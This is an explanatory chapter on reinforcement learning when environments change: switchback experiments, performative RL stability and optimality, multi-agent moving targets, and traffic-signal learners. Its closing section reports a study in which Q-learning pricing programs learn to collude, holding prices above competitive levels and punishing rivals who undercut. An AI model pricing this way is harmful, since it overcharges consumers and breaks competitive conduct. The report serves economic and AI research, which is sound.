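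The second weight is also unnecessary if the change is known to be exogenous, and dropping it reduces the variance. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) use repeating patterns in such cases. To forecast a policy's value next Monday, their estimator OPFV can give weight only to records from past Mondays, multiplying each by about seven to make up for the discarded days. It then applies the usual importance weights and uses a regression model to account for differences between Mondays. Shimizu and colleagues argue that Prognosticator has too little data in each period and that a simple curve through past periods often extrapolates badly.

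On a month of records from the video app Kuaishou, policies trained with OPFV scored an average of 1.67 on the following month, against 1.39 for Prognosticator. The score is based on how much of each recommended video people watch. The standard deviations over ten runs were about 0.6, so the difference is about one standard error. Simulations with strong seasonal patterns support OPFV more clearly. But OPFV models rewards as depending on the time and the current action, not on earlier actions. If the old recommender had gradually bored its viewers, OPFV would carry that boredom over into its forecast for a new recommender.

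### Why splitting users can mislead

When a log lacks the necessary variation, engineers can create it by experiment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes practical applications as a cycle in which a team deploys a learning system, analyses the data and deploys a revised version. Each revision varies the policy, but comparing performance before and after a single revision also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. In digital health, a great deal can change within a few years.

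The usual method is an *A/B test*, which runs both policies at once on randomly chosen groups. Outside changes such as the weather then affect both groups equally and drop out of the comparison. But any change the policies make to an environment the groups share also drops out.

In a hypothetical warehouse shared by two robot fleets of equal size, the rough fleet makes 5,000 hard stops over a year and the gentle fleet makes 1,000. Under the skid formula used earlier, the total of 6,000 hard stops raises the chance of a skid on a mild day to 8%. Both fleets skid at that rate because they share a floor, so the test shows no difference between them, even though the rate would have been 12% if all the robots had been rough and 4% if all had been gentle.

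An A/B test can also show an effect where there is none. Suppose 200 customers compete each hour for 100 couriers, and a new app lets its users order slightly faster. If half the customers get the app, they might book 60 couriers and leave 40 for the others. The app seems to increase deliveries by half, but if everyone had it, there would still be 100 deliveries an hour.

Statisticians call this *interference*. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (2022) describes the same problem in online shops, where buyers in the test group use up stock that the control group would have bought. The resulting bias matters more because the real effects of most changes are tiny. Randomising sellers instead of buyers does not help. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) discuss the problem for both designs in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation*.

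### Switching the whole system

A *switchback* experiment avoids interference between groups by alternating the whole system between two policies over time. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018), engineers at the delivery company DoorDash, used this method because simple A/B tests often failed for their dispatch system. They switched entire regions between the old and new versions. The idea goes back to feeding trials in the 1930s and 1940s, in which researchers alternated the diets of the same dairy cows.

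Because the policies take turns, each starts in conditions that the other left behind, an effect called *carryover*. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that compares two ways of assigning drivers. A greedy rule always sends the nearest driver, while a more careful rule keeps drivers near places where demand will soon rise. Just after a switch, the new rule works with drivers positioned by the old one, which helps the greedy rule and hurts the careful one. The experiment therefore underestimates the benefit of the careful rule.

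Suppose the greedy rule would settle at 100 rides an hour and the careful rule at 110, and half of the remaining gap to the new level closes each hour after a switch. If the company alternates the rules every four hours, it measures a difference of about 5.6 rides an hour instead of 10. If it discards the first two hours of each block, the measured difference rises to about 8.2.

Hu and Wager prove that carryover slows learning from a switchback experiment. The error of the standard comparison of averages shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the experiment's length, instead of the T^(−1/2) achieved without carryover. Halving the error therefore takes an experiment eight times as long instead of four. Discarding the hours after each switch nearly restores the faster rate, but it can introduce a new bias if the policies differ more in those hours than in the rest. They remove this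 bias by choosing the policy for each block with a coin toss. Half the time the policy stays the same, so they can keep the early hours of those blocks. They count these hours about twice to make up for the discarded ones.

The model separates exogenous from agent-induced change. Weather, holidays and demand may vary in any way, while drivers' positions respond to the policy. The experiment estimates the difference in outcomes between always using one policy and always using the other under the outside conditions that occurred. A result from December therefore applies to that December's weather and holidays, and extending it to July requires further assumptions.

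Long experiments can still contain little information. A two-week test that records results every minute has 20,160 observations, but with four-hour blocks the policy is chosen only 84 times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) identifies the number of these choices as the main limit on precision and proposes a series of experiments to find out how long carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) adds a test for whether carryover exists, which works even with few observations. A positive result indicates that past actions affect present outcomes, but the effect may be an ordinary change of state rather than a change in the rules.

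Switchbacks work poorly when a policy's effects take a long time to appear. Feng and Bauman (2022), in *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments*, describe this problem at DoorDash, where couriers need time to learn how a new feature works. Short blocks end before couriers have learned, and long blocks leave too few comparisons.

Permanent effects are harder still to handle. Hu and Wager assume that the influence of past actions fades, which isn't true of a floor that stays polished. If the warehouse alternated between rough and gentle driving, every gentle week would start with the wear from all the rough weeks before it, and discarding the first few days would not help. The company could instead compare how quickly the skid rate rises during each kind of week. If it owned enough warehouses, it could also assign each building one driving style for a whole year,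 because rough driving in one building doesn't polish the floor in another.

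## Environments that respond to the deployed policy

A company that uses one driving style in each warehouse for a year learns how that style affects conditions on the floor. Theorists generalise this by treating the rules of the environment as a function of the policy in force. The idea comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to predict an outcome. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that affect their own outcomes, like the bank's forecasts of default. A model trained on past borrowers can be wrong about new ones, because an older model set the interest rates that the past borrowers paid. Organisations often respond by retraining on new data and redeploying. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, this cycle settles on a model that best fits the data it generates. One condition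 is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended performative prediction to sequential decisions. In this framework, the environment's transitions P_π and rewards r_π depend on the deployed policy π. This covers a shop whose competitors read the terms of its pricing program and respond to them. The problem is harder than performative prediction because a change in transitions also changes which states the agent can reach.

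Let V(π′; π) be the expected return of policy π′ in the environment that π produces. The *performative value* of π is V(π; π), which is what π earns once the environment has responded to it. A policy π is

- *performatively stable* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′
- *performatively optimal* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′.

A policy π is stable if no other policy would do better in the environment that π produced. It is optimal if no other policy would do better once the environment has responded to that other policy. Ordinary regret likewise holds the environment fixed when comparing policies, while policy regret lets it respond, so a stable policy can have no ordinary regret and still have high policy regret.

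Mandal and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with a single state and two actions. If the policy plays action a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and action b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. For example, a could be a promotion that loses its appeal with frequent use but brings in customers who later pay full price, and b could be a full-price sale. The average reward per step is

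θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ)

This is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. The table gives the rewards for ε = 0.2.

| θ | Reward of a | Reward of b | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

Whenever θ is above zero, b has a higher reward than a. An agent that retrains on its own data therefore stops playing a, and the reward of b falls to 1/2. Both actions then have the same reward, so the agent has no reason to change. Always playing b is the only stable policy, and its reward per step is ε/8 lower than the optimal policy's. Starting from the optimal policy wouldn't help, because b also has the higher reward in data collected at θ = 1/4.

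### Retraining until nothing changes

In repeated retraining, the agent deploys a policy, observes the resulting rules, computes the best policy for those rules as if they were fixed, and deploys that policy next.

This process can't settle if no stable policy exists. Suppose a warehouse robot can use an east door or a west door, and each morning a screen shows what share of its trips it will make through each. Staff with crates to send wait by the door with the larger share, or by the east door if the shares are equal, and their crates block it. Whichever door they block, the robot would do better that day by always using the other, so no policy is the best one for the conditions it creates.

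Mandal and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting how strongly the rules can respond. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d, where d(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The *sensitivity* assumption is that, for any two occupancy measures d and d′,

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖

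The double bars denote Euclidean distance, so ε_r and ε_p limit how fast rewards and transitions can change as the policy changes. Under this assumption, at least one stable policy exists.

The proof uses occupancy measures because blending two optimal policies in every state may not give an optimal policy. One policy might always take the east aisle and drive badly in the west aisle, which it never enters, while another does the opposite. A robot that blends them enters both aisles and sometimes drives badly in each. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that takes each aisle half the time and drives well in both.

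Even if a stable policy exists, retraining may alternate between policies on either side of it. When the environment's rules are fixed, the best policy usually chooses a single action in each state, so a tiny change in rewards can make it switch to a different action. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², from the total reward. This *regularisation* discourages the agent from relying heavily on a few actions, and a larger λ makes the best policy change less when the rules change.

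The effect is easy to calculate in the example with actions a and b. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, retraining on the penalised reward turns θ into

1/2 − (0.02/λ)θ

or into zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, an agent that starts at θ = 0 moves to 1/2, then back to 0, and repeats this forever. With λ = 0.04, it moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and gradually settles at 1/3. It then earns about 0.522 per step, close to the optimal 0.525, but this is luck. A much larger λ would push θ towards 1/2, where the average reward is back to 0.5.

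The main theorem in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* guarantees convergence if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states. The policy it converges to is stable for the penalised reward. Convergence is fast when the condition holds. If γ is 0.9 and λ is twice the threshold, 31 rounds are enough to bring the occupancy measure within 0.01 of the stable one.

But the condition is demanding. With 10 states and γ = 0.9, λ has to exceed about 3.8 million times (2ε_r + 50ε_p). If ε_r and ε_p are both 0.01, the threshold is about 2 million. With four actions, the penalty is then at least 2.5 million for every policy, while the total reward can't exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. The agent would therefore spread its visits as evenly as possible and practically ignore the rewards. For λ = 1 to meet the condition, 2ε_r + 50ε_p has to be below 0.0000003, so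 the environment can hardly respond at all.

The condition guarantees convergence but is much stronger than necessary. In the example with a and b, it requires λ to exceed 4,800, although any λ above 0.02 is enough for convergence. Mandal and colleagues also bound how much worse the resulting policy can be, on the original reward, than a stable or an optimal one. Both bounds shrink to zero as the environment's sensitivity approaches zero, so the choice between stable and optimal policies matters little when the environment responds very weakly to the policy.

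Their experiments also suggest that retraining works under milder conditions. In a small grid world, a principal agent steers a shared actor towards a goal, and follower agents can overrule its direction by majority vote but incur a penalty for doing so. Each follower plans with its own slightly altered map. The followers adapt every time the principal retrains, and a parameter β sets how sharply they do so. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining settled when the followers' response was smooth enough but failed at β = 200. With β fixed at 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and did so faster as λ increased. Retraining also worked when the principal took one small step towards the best policy each round instead of computing it in full, but it diverged when the steps were too large. These results agree with the direction of the theory and show that a λ of about 1 can be enough in a small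 problem.

### Slow responses and corrupted data

People rarely adapt to a new policy at once. In Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues' *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), each round's rules depend on the previous round's rules as well as on the policy:

Pₜ = 𝒫(πₜ, Pₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) and rₜ = ℛ(πₜ, Pₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The model requires that keeping one policy in place always leads to the same final rules, whatever the rules were at the start. A policy is stable if it is optimal under the final rules it produces. The model fits staff who gradually learn how a robot behaves, but not a floor that keeps wearing down under the same driving style.

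An agent that retrains every round learns from data collected while the environment's rules are still changing. It can instead keep each policy for k rounds and retrain only on data from the last one. Rank and colleagues adapt this method from work on performative prediction and call it delayed repeated retraining. If each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the final rules, closing 99% of the original gap takes 44 rounds, and the agent discards the data from the first 43.

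Their own algorithm, *mixed delayed repeated retraining* (MDRR), uses data from all k rounds but takes v times as much from each round as from the one before. With k = 3 and v = 2, the three rounds supply 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the data. When rules change slowly, older data are still informative, so v can be close to 1. Their experiments use k = 3 and v = 1.1 by default, so no round has to supply more than 37% of the data. MDRR helps most when data are scarce.

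Rank and colleagues compared the three methods in a two-agent version of the grid world. In each round, the second agent's policy was a weighted average of its new response and its previous policy. With a weight of 0.5 on the new response, the second agent completes 88% of its adjustment to a fixed policy in three rounds, compared with 39% with a weight of 0.15. MDRR settled fastest in both cases, although it retrained only every third round. However, this comparison doesn't show which method earned the most reward, because it measures how quickly each method approached the average of its own last ten occupancy measures, after nearly 12,000 deployments.

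Bad data are more harmful when the environment responds, because a policy trained on them changes the rules that generate the next round's data. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) considers an attacker who can replace some fraction of the records with anything, for example by creating fake accounts on a recommender system. Because a single extreme record can move an ordinary average arbitrarily far, the paper's method replaces the averages used in training with estimates that limit the effect of extreme values. Retraining then converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction, so reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% would halve the error.

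### Searching for the optimal policy

All these methods are designed to find a stable policy, and which one they find can depend on the initial policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) demonstrates this in a simulation with 5 states and 4 actions, where the reward for an action equals the policy's probability of taking it. Under a policy that chooses at random, every action gives a reward of 0.25 and leads to the same next states, so retraining offers no improvement and the policy stays the same. A policy that always took the same action would receive a reward of 1 per step.

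Their alternative estimates the effect of a small policy change by deploying the policy with the change and with its opposite, letting the environment respond to each. In the example with a and b, an agent at θ = 0.1 could try 0.05 and 0.15, which earn 0.509 and 0.521 per step. It would learn to play a more often, while an agent that retrained on the data from θ = 0.1 would stop playing a. With more states and actions, the method changes the policy in many random directions and combines the results into an estimate of the slope. In the simulation, it escaped the random policy and earned more than retraining, with and without the regularisation term.

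This approach requires no model of the environment's response, but it needs many deployments. The simulation ran 401 rounds and tried 1,000 directions in each, with two policies per direction, for a total of 802,000 policy evaluations. A computer can run these in under two hours, but they would be impractical for a company that had to wait a week for its customers to respond to each policy. According to the theory, a tenfold increase in accuracy requires at least 10,000 times as many evaluations.

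The guarantee also requires the rules to change smoothly with the policy and the agent to visit every state reasonably often. The regularisation, which rewards randomness in the policy, must outweigh the environment's response, but in Chen and Huang's formula a larger λ can't always achieve this. Even in the most favourable case with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, no λ is large enough if the sensitivity of the transitions to the policy exceeds about 0.0000007. As with retraining, the method worked in a simulation where the environment responded much more strongly than this.

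A formula for the slope can replace some of the trial deployments. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, show that the slope has three parts. One is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the environment as fixed. The others come from the change in rewards and the change in transitions that the new policy causes. In the example with a and b, transitions play no role, and the slope of the average reward is

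−2εθ + ε(1 − 2θ) = ε(1 − 4θ)

The term −2εθ is the ordinary gradient, which always favours b. The term ε(1 − 2θ) is the effect of θ on the two rewards. The two terms cancel at θ = 1/4, the optimal policy. Retraining uses only the ordinary gradient, so it continues to θ = 0.

Basu and colleagues also simulate a bank whose approval rate gradually shifts the average credit score of future applicants. Over 20 runs, a lending rule that accounted for this shift earned more on average than the best rule for the initial applicants. In experiments on standard problems, their algorithm PePG earned significantly higher returns than two retraining methods, including MDRR. But to use the formula, the agent must know or estimate how rewards and transitions change with the policy.

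PePG's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its experimental results. For one broad class of environments, the algorithm comes within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimal value, plus an error that more computation can reduce. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can achieve a discounted return above 1/(1 − γ), so a policy with zero return could satisfy the guarantee.

### When the response can jump

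The sensitivity assumption is hard to verify, and it fails for the warehouse doors, where a shift from 49% to 50% moves the whole crowd from the west door to the east. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies what a learner can achieve without this assumption by randomising over policies. A *mixture* assigns a probability to each of several policies, and the agent draws one at the start of every episode. The environment responds to the policy drawn, so the results don't cover people who get used to the mixture as a whole.

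A mixture of policies solves the door problem. Each morning, the robot draws one of two policies with equal probability. One sends 51% of its trips through the east door, and the other sends 49%. The crowd blocks the door that the robot uses more that day, so 49% of trips get through. If the crowd's blocking pattern stayed the same, a robot that always used one door would get through 50% of the time, because that door is clear on half of the days. This is only one percentage point better, and the advantage disappears as both policies approach an even split. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that mixtures make stability possible in performative prediction however the environment responds.

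Mandal shows that this result doesn't extend to sequences of decisions. The *global stability gap* is the most that a single alternative policy π′ could gain, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produce:

max over π′ of { average of V(π′; π) − average of V(π; π) }

where both averages are over policies π drawn from the mixture. A mixture with no gap is globally stable.

The *local stability gap* uses a simpler comparison. For each state, we calculate what the agent would gain by following π′ there once and then returning to π, and we weight these gains by how often π visits each state. The full gain from switching to π′ would instead weight them by how often π′ visits each state, so the local gap is a good approximation only for small changes to the policy.

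A simple algorithm can make the local gap as small as we like in any environment, however abruptly it responds. After each deployment, it updates the probability of every action in every state:

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) · exp(η · wₜ(s) · Qₜ(s,a))

Here Qₜ(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following πₜ, wₜ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in that state, and η sets the step size. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Actions with higher returns become more likely, especially in states that the agent visits often. After T rounds, an equal mixture of all T policies has a local gap of at most

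√(S · ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)²

where A is the number of actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, getting the gap down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, takes about 69,000 deployments. The agent then has to keep all 69,000 policies and draw from them. If the agent has to estimate returns from samples, it must also be able to start trial runs from any state and action it chooses, which is easy in a simulator but not in a warehouse.

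### The survival chain

The local gap can be small even when the global gap is large. Mandal's example, which the AI model Fable 5 generated, is a chain of H stages. At each stage the agent takes action 1 or action 2. One of them is safe, and the other ends the run with probability q. An agent that survives all H stages earns a reward of 1 per step from then on. The safe action is action 1 at every stage in version A of the chain and action 2 at every stage in version B. The environment is always the version in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

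In an example with two stages, the unsafe action is always fatal. With γ = 0.9, survival is worth 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. The agent chooses between two policies with equal probability. One takes action 1 with probability 51% at each stage and faces version B, and the other takes it with probability 49% and faces version A. In both cases, the agent survives each stage with probability 49%. The table compares this mixture with two alternatives in the same environments.

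| Behaviour | Survival in A | Survival in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Action 1 at one stage, the mixture's policy at the other | 49% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Action 1 at both stages | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Changing the behaviour at only one stage barely helps, because the agent still has to get through the other, but changing it at both doubles the chance of survival. The local gap is the sum of the gains from changing one stage at a time, so it shrinks towards zero as the two policies approach 50%, while the global gap stays above 2.

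No other mixture solves the problem. Whatever policy the agent draws, it faces the version that is worse for that policy and survives at most a quarter of the time. In each version, either always taking action 1 or always taking action 2 guarantees survival. For any mixture, at least one of these two policies would therefore survive at least half the time on average against the versions the agent faces, so the global gap is at least 8.1 × (1/2 − 1/4), or about 2. With a single stage, the chain is equivalent to the two doors, and mixtures work.

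Global stability becomes approximately achievable if the transitions stay within a limited range. Mandal assumes that, for every state and action, the transition probabilities under any policy differ from some fixed reference by at most ε_P, adding up the differences over all possible next states. Within this range they may jump in any way, and there is no limit on changes in rewards. An alternative policy then visits nearly the same states in every environment, so gains measured state by state add up to roughly its full gain. An algorithm like the one above, but without the weight wₜ(s), achieves a global gap of at most

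√(ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)² + γε_P / (1 − γ)³

More rounds reduce only the first term. With γ = 0.9, the second term is 900ε_P. To keep it below 1, ε_P has to be at most about 0.0011. For the warehouse robot, this means no policy could move the chance of a skid on a given stop by more than about 0.06 percentage points from the reference.

Some of this error is unavoidable. In the two-stage chain, ε_P equals q, and by the argument above the global gap is at least 8.1q²/4, or about 2ε_P², for every mixture. Even an agent that knew exactly how the environment would respond could not get below this gap. Mandal also proves a larger lower bound, about 1.1ε_P for γ = 0.9, and describes it as unavoidable, but the proof assumes limited data. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.1, it covers learners with at most 83 trial runs. The environment in that proof has a single decision and one hidden action, which gives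 more reward than the others only while the policy takes it less than half the time. A learner with enough data could find this action and use the same kind of mixture as for the doors. The permanent error for a given ε_P therefore lies between 2ε_P² and 900ε_P.

With several learners, a locally stable mixture can have a large global gap even in a fixed environment. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) prove convergence to approximately stable outcomes for a special class of such games in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*.

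### Is a stable policy good enough?

Chen and Huang, as well as Basu and colleagues, object that stability is the wrong goal because a stable policy can earn much less than an optimal one. Their objection is strongest in the example with a and b, where the only stable policy is worse than the optimal one. In Chen and Huang's simulation, by contrast, always taking the same action is also stable without regularisation. Retraining got stuck because it started from a bad stable policy, so a better starting point might have avoided this.

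Mandal replies that optimality is a more specialised target and that methods for reaching it need extra conditions on the policy or the environment. These methods do rely on a smooth response, while the algorithm for local stability works with any response. But local stability can guarantee little, since in the survival chain a locally stable mixture can survive half as often as a policy that always takes the same action. Global stability rules this out, but it requires limits on the response that may be as hard to verify as smoothness.

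An organisation can also find a stable policy using only the data it already collects. To find an optimal one, it needs either a model of the response or many trial deployments, some of which will earn less reward than the current policy. It may be able to combine the two approaches by retraining first and then testing small changes to the resulting policy. In the example with a and b, this would work from the stable policy at θ = 0, because raising θ to 0.05 increases the average reward from 0.5 to 0.509.

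A stable policy is also easier to keep, because retraining on its data gives the same policy again. An optimal policy, however, can look suboptimal in the data it generates. At θ = 1/4, a earns 0.45 and b earns 0.55, so an engineer who didn't know that the environment responds to the policy would probably remove a. The engineer would need records from other values of θ to see that b earns 0.55 because the agent sometimes plays a.

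## Other learning agents as a source of change

Performative reinforcement learning treats everything that reacts to a policy as a single response function. Often the reaction comes from other learners, such as a competitor's pricing program or a second robot in the same aisle. Each learner has its own rewards and way of learning, and the first agent is part of its environment. Its behaviour is therefore easier to predict than an unexplained shift in the rules, and the first agent can sometimes steer it.

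### The moving target

A *Markov game* extends the MDP to several agents. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a reward function for each player. All players act at once, and the next state and everyone's rewards depend on the whole combination of actions. Take two players, and let T(s'|s,a,b) be the probability of reaching state s' when our agent plays a and the other plays b. If the other player follows the policy μ(b|s), our agent in effect faces the rules

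p(s'|s,a) = Σ μ(b|s) · T(s'|s,a,b) and r(s,a) = Σ μ(b|s) · R(s,a,b), summed over b

where R is our agent's reward. As long as μ is fixed, these averages are fixed too, and the agent faces an ordinary MDP however randomly the other player behaves. Once the other player learns, μ changes over time and both averages shift, although T and R have stayed the same. The best policy is a best response to μ, so it shifts as well. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call this the moving target problem. They use "opponent" for any other agent, friendly or not, and we'll do the same.

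In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, showing heads earns the matcher

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

on average. At q = 0.5 this is 0. If the opponent drifts to q = 0.8, heads earns 0.6 and tails loses 0.6. To a matcher that records only its own actions and rewards, heads looks like a lever whose average payout has risen.

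An opponent can react to an agent without learning. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Whatever the other player does, defecting improves a player's payoff in that round by 1. *Tit-for-tat*, a strategy for repeated play, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. This rule never changes, so an agent whose state includes its own last action faces a stationary problem. If the state omits that action, the opponent's behaviour appears to shift as the agent changes its own behaviour. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret grows by about 1 per round, because constant cooperation would have earned −1 instead of −2.

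### Does the opponent learn from us?

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an opponent by a function τ that maps the history of play, h, to the opponent's current policy. Under the counterfactual test, the opponent's learning is an agent-induced source of change if replacing our own actions in h with others would change τ(h), and an exogenous source otherwise.

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies practises every evening against a training program and drifts from 50% heads to 80% as a result. It would have drifted the same way whoever it played during the day, so the matcher can extrapolate the trend and show heads. If the opponent instead learns from the matcher's play, it shows tails more often as the matcher shows heads more often, and a forecast based on past play fails as soon as the matcher acts on it. Most real opponents change for both reasons. A competitor's pricing program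 learns from our prices, but also from its own costs and the prices of every other shop.

Hyper-Q, one of the algorithms in the survey, has convergence guarantees that follow this distinction. It extends Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, by adding the opponents' estimated strategy and the agent's own current strategy to the state. It converges to the right values if the opponents are stationary or change by a rule that depends only on themselves. It also converges if they accurately estimate the agent's strategy and adapt to it by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on earlier history. This last kind of change is agent-induced, and Hyper-Q can handle it because the state includes the agent's strategy, which drives the change.

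Including the players' strategies in the state makes the state space much larger. If two players have five actions each and the agent rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, each player has 1,001 possible strategies, which gives about a million combinations for every original state.

### Five ways of coping

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five groups, from least to most sophisticated, by how they deal with changes in an opponent's behavior. The simplest algorithms ignore the changes. In *fictitious play*, for example, an agent counts how often the opponent has taken each action and responds as though those frequencies were permanent. Suppose that in matching pennies the opponent shows heads in 80 of the first 100 rounds and tails in every round after that. An agent trying to match the opponent will keep showing heads for about 60 more rounds, losing each one, until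 the counts are level.

Other algorithms adapt to changing opponents by forgetting old information. WoLF-PHC (WoLF stands for "win or learn fast") compares its current policy with the average of its past policies. It takes small learning steps when the current policy is doing better than that average and large ones when it is doing worse. It was designed to converge when two copies play each other, and it loses its convergence guarantees against an opponent that learns in some other way.

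A third approach is to prepare for a particular kind of opponent. Minimax-Q assumes that the opponent tries to minimize the agent's reward, and chooses the policy that does best in that case. In matching pennies, this policy shows heads half the time and earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does. The policy is safe, but it earns 0 even against an opponent who shows heads 80% of the time, against whom a less cautious player could average 0.6 per round.

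An agent can also learn a model of its opponent. RL-CD builds a separate model for each pattern of behaviour it meets, so it doesn't have to relearn a pattern that returns. It assumes that the opponent rarely switches between patterns. But these models don't include the opponent's reasons for switching. In matching pennies, if the opponent switches to tails whenever the agent, as the matcher, has settled on heads, the agent may learn both patterns perfectly without discovering that its own play triggers the switch.

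The most sophisticated algorithms have a *theory of mind*: they model an opponent who is modelling them. In matching pennies, if the opponent expects the matcher to show heads, it will show tails, so the matcher should show tails too. An opponent who reasons one step further will show heads and win. The *interactive POMDP* formalizes this reasoning, but its designers have to specify the strategies at the lowest level of reasoning in advance, and computing the best response can take a lot of computation.

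The survey also compares what the algorithms need to observe and how fast a change in the opponent's policy they can handle. Some need only the agent's own rewards. Others need the opponent's actions, both its actions and its rewards, or the complete reward function from the start. Opponents may be fixed, slow or abrupt, where "slow" means the distance between consecutive policies stays below a small limit. More sophisticated reasoning does not imply an ability to handle faster change, since five of the seven theory-of-mind entries in the survey's classification assume an opponent that does not adapt.

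None of these categories is defined by whether the agent causes the opponent's changes. Most of the algorithms respond to changes without trying to influence them. One exception is Manipulator, in the group that prepares for particular opponents, which can use a strategy called Godfather. Godfather offers the opponent a deal that benefits both players, and if the opponent refuses, it limits the opponent to the reward they could have guaranteed themselves.

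### Sixteen traffic signals

*Quantifying the impact of non-stationarity in reinforcement learning-based traffic signal control* (Alegre et al., 2021) examines how much harm other learners do in practice. It simulates a four-by-four grid of streets with a signal at each of the 16 intersections. Each signal is a separate Q-learner that sees only its own intersection and is rewarded for reducing the waiting time there. The traffic also changes every 20,000 time steps. In one pattern, a car enters each of the eight streets every 3 seconds. In the other, a car enters each west–east street every 2 seconds and each north–south street every 6 seconds, so the total stays the same.

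Under the balanced pattern, the learners cut total waiting time to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for a fixed schedule with 35 seconds of green in each direction. Waiting times jumped when the traffic pattern first changed. Signals that sensed both the queue and approaching cars soon recovered, and later changes hardly affected them. Signals that sensed only the queue did badly again when the unbalanced pattern returned, because they had overwritten what they had learned about it. When the experimenters also reduced the queue reading from ten levels to four, waiting times after a change rose up to threefold.

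These results compare outside changes in traffic under good and bad sensors, and Alegre et al. conclude that better sensors may help more than cleverer algorithms. They did not measure the effect of the other learners separately, remarking only that it seemed to be a minor obstacle and would probably be clearer in more complex scenarios. One could measure it by freezing 15 of the signals and seeing how much faster the last one learns.

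The layout of the grid probably helped as well. Every street is one-way, running south or east, so a car that has passed a signal never comes back to it. A signal's learning changes the traffic that reaches the signals downstream, but the downstream signals can affect it only if their queues back up to its intersection. For a downstream signal, the learning upstream is therefore mostly exogenous. The obstacle might be larger on two-way streets, where a signal's decisions could change what its neighbours learn, and their new behaviour could then affect the signal.

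### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers in the same market react to one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and knew nothing about the market beforehand, but each could base its price on the prices of recent rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and let each session continue until the programs' behaviour settled. It was not guaranteed to settle, because every program faced rivals that were still experimenting and learning.

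The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. If one of them cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Prices were lower with more sellers, but substantial collusion remained with three or four.

The punishments matter because high prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn. In an earlier study of programs that chose quantities, Waltman and Kaymak found that output was lowest, and prices therefore highest, when the programs had no memory and so could not punish one another. Calvano and colleagues showed that their programs' strategies were close to optimal responses to one another.

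Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one day, after which the rival keeps both at the competitive price for three days. If we replay a log with the rival's prices held fixed, undercutting seems to gain 5 every day. In reality it gains 5 once and then loses 4 on each of three days. With a discount factor of 0.8, those losses are worth

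4 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) ≈ 7.8

so the shop should keep its price high. Once both programs have stopped learning, the punishment is a predictable change of state, since recent prices are part of the state. The agent-induced change of rules came earlier, while each program's pricing was teaching the other when to punish.

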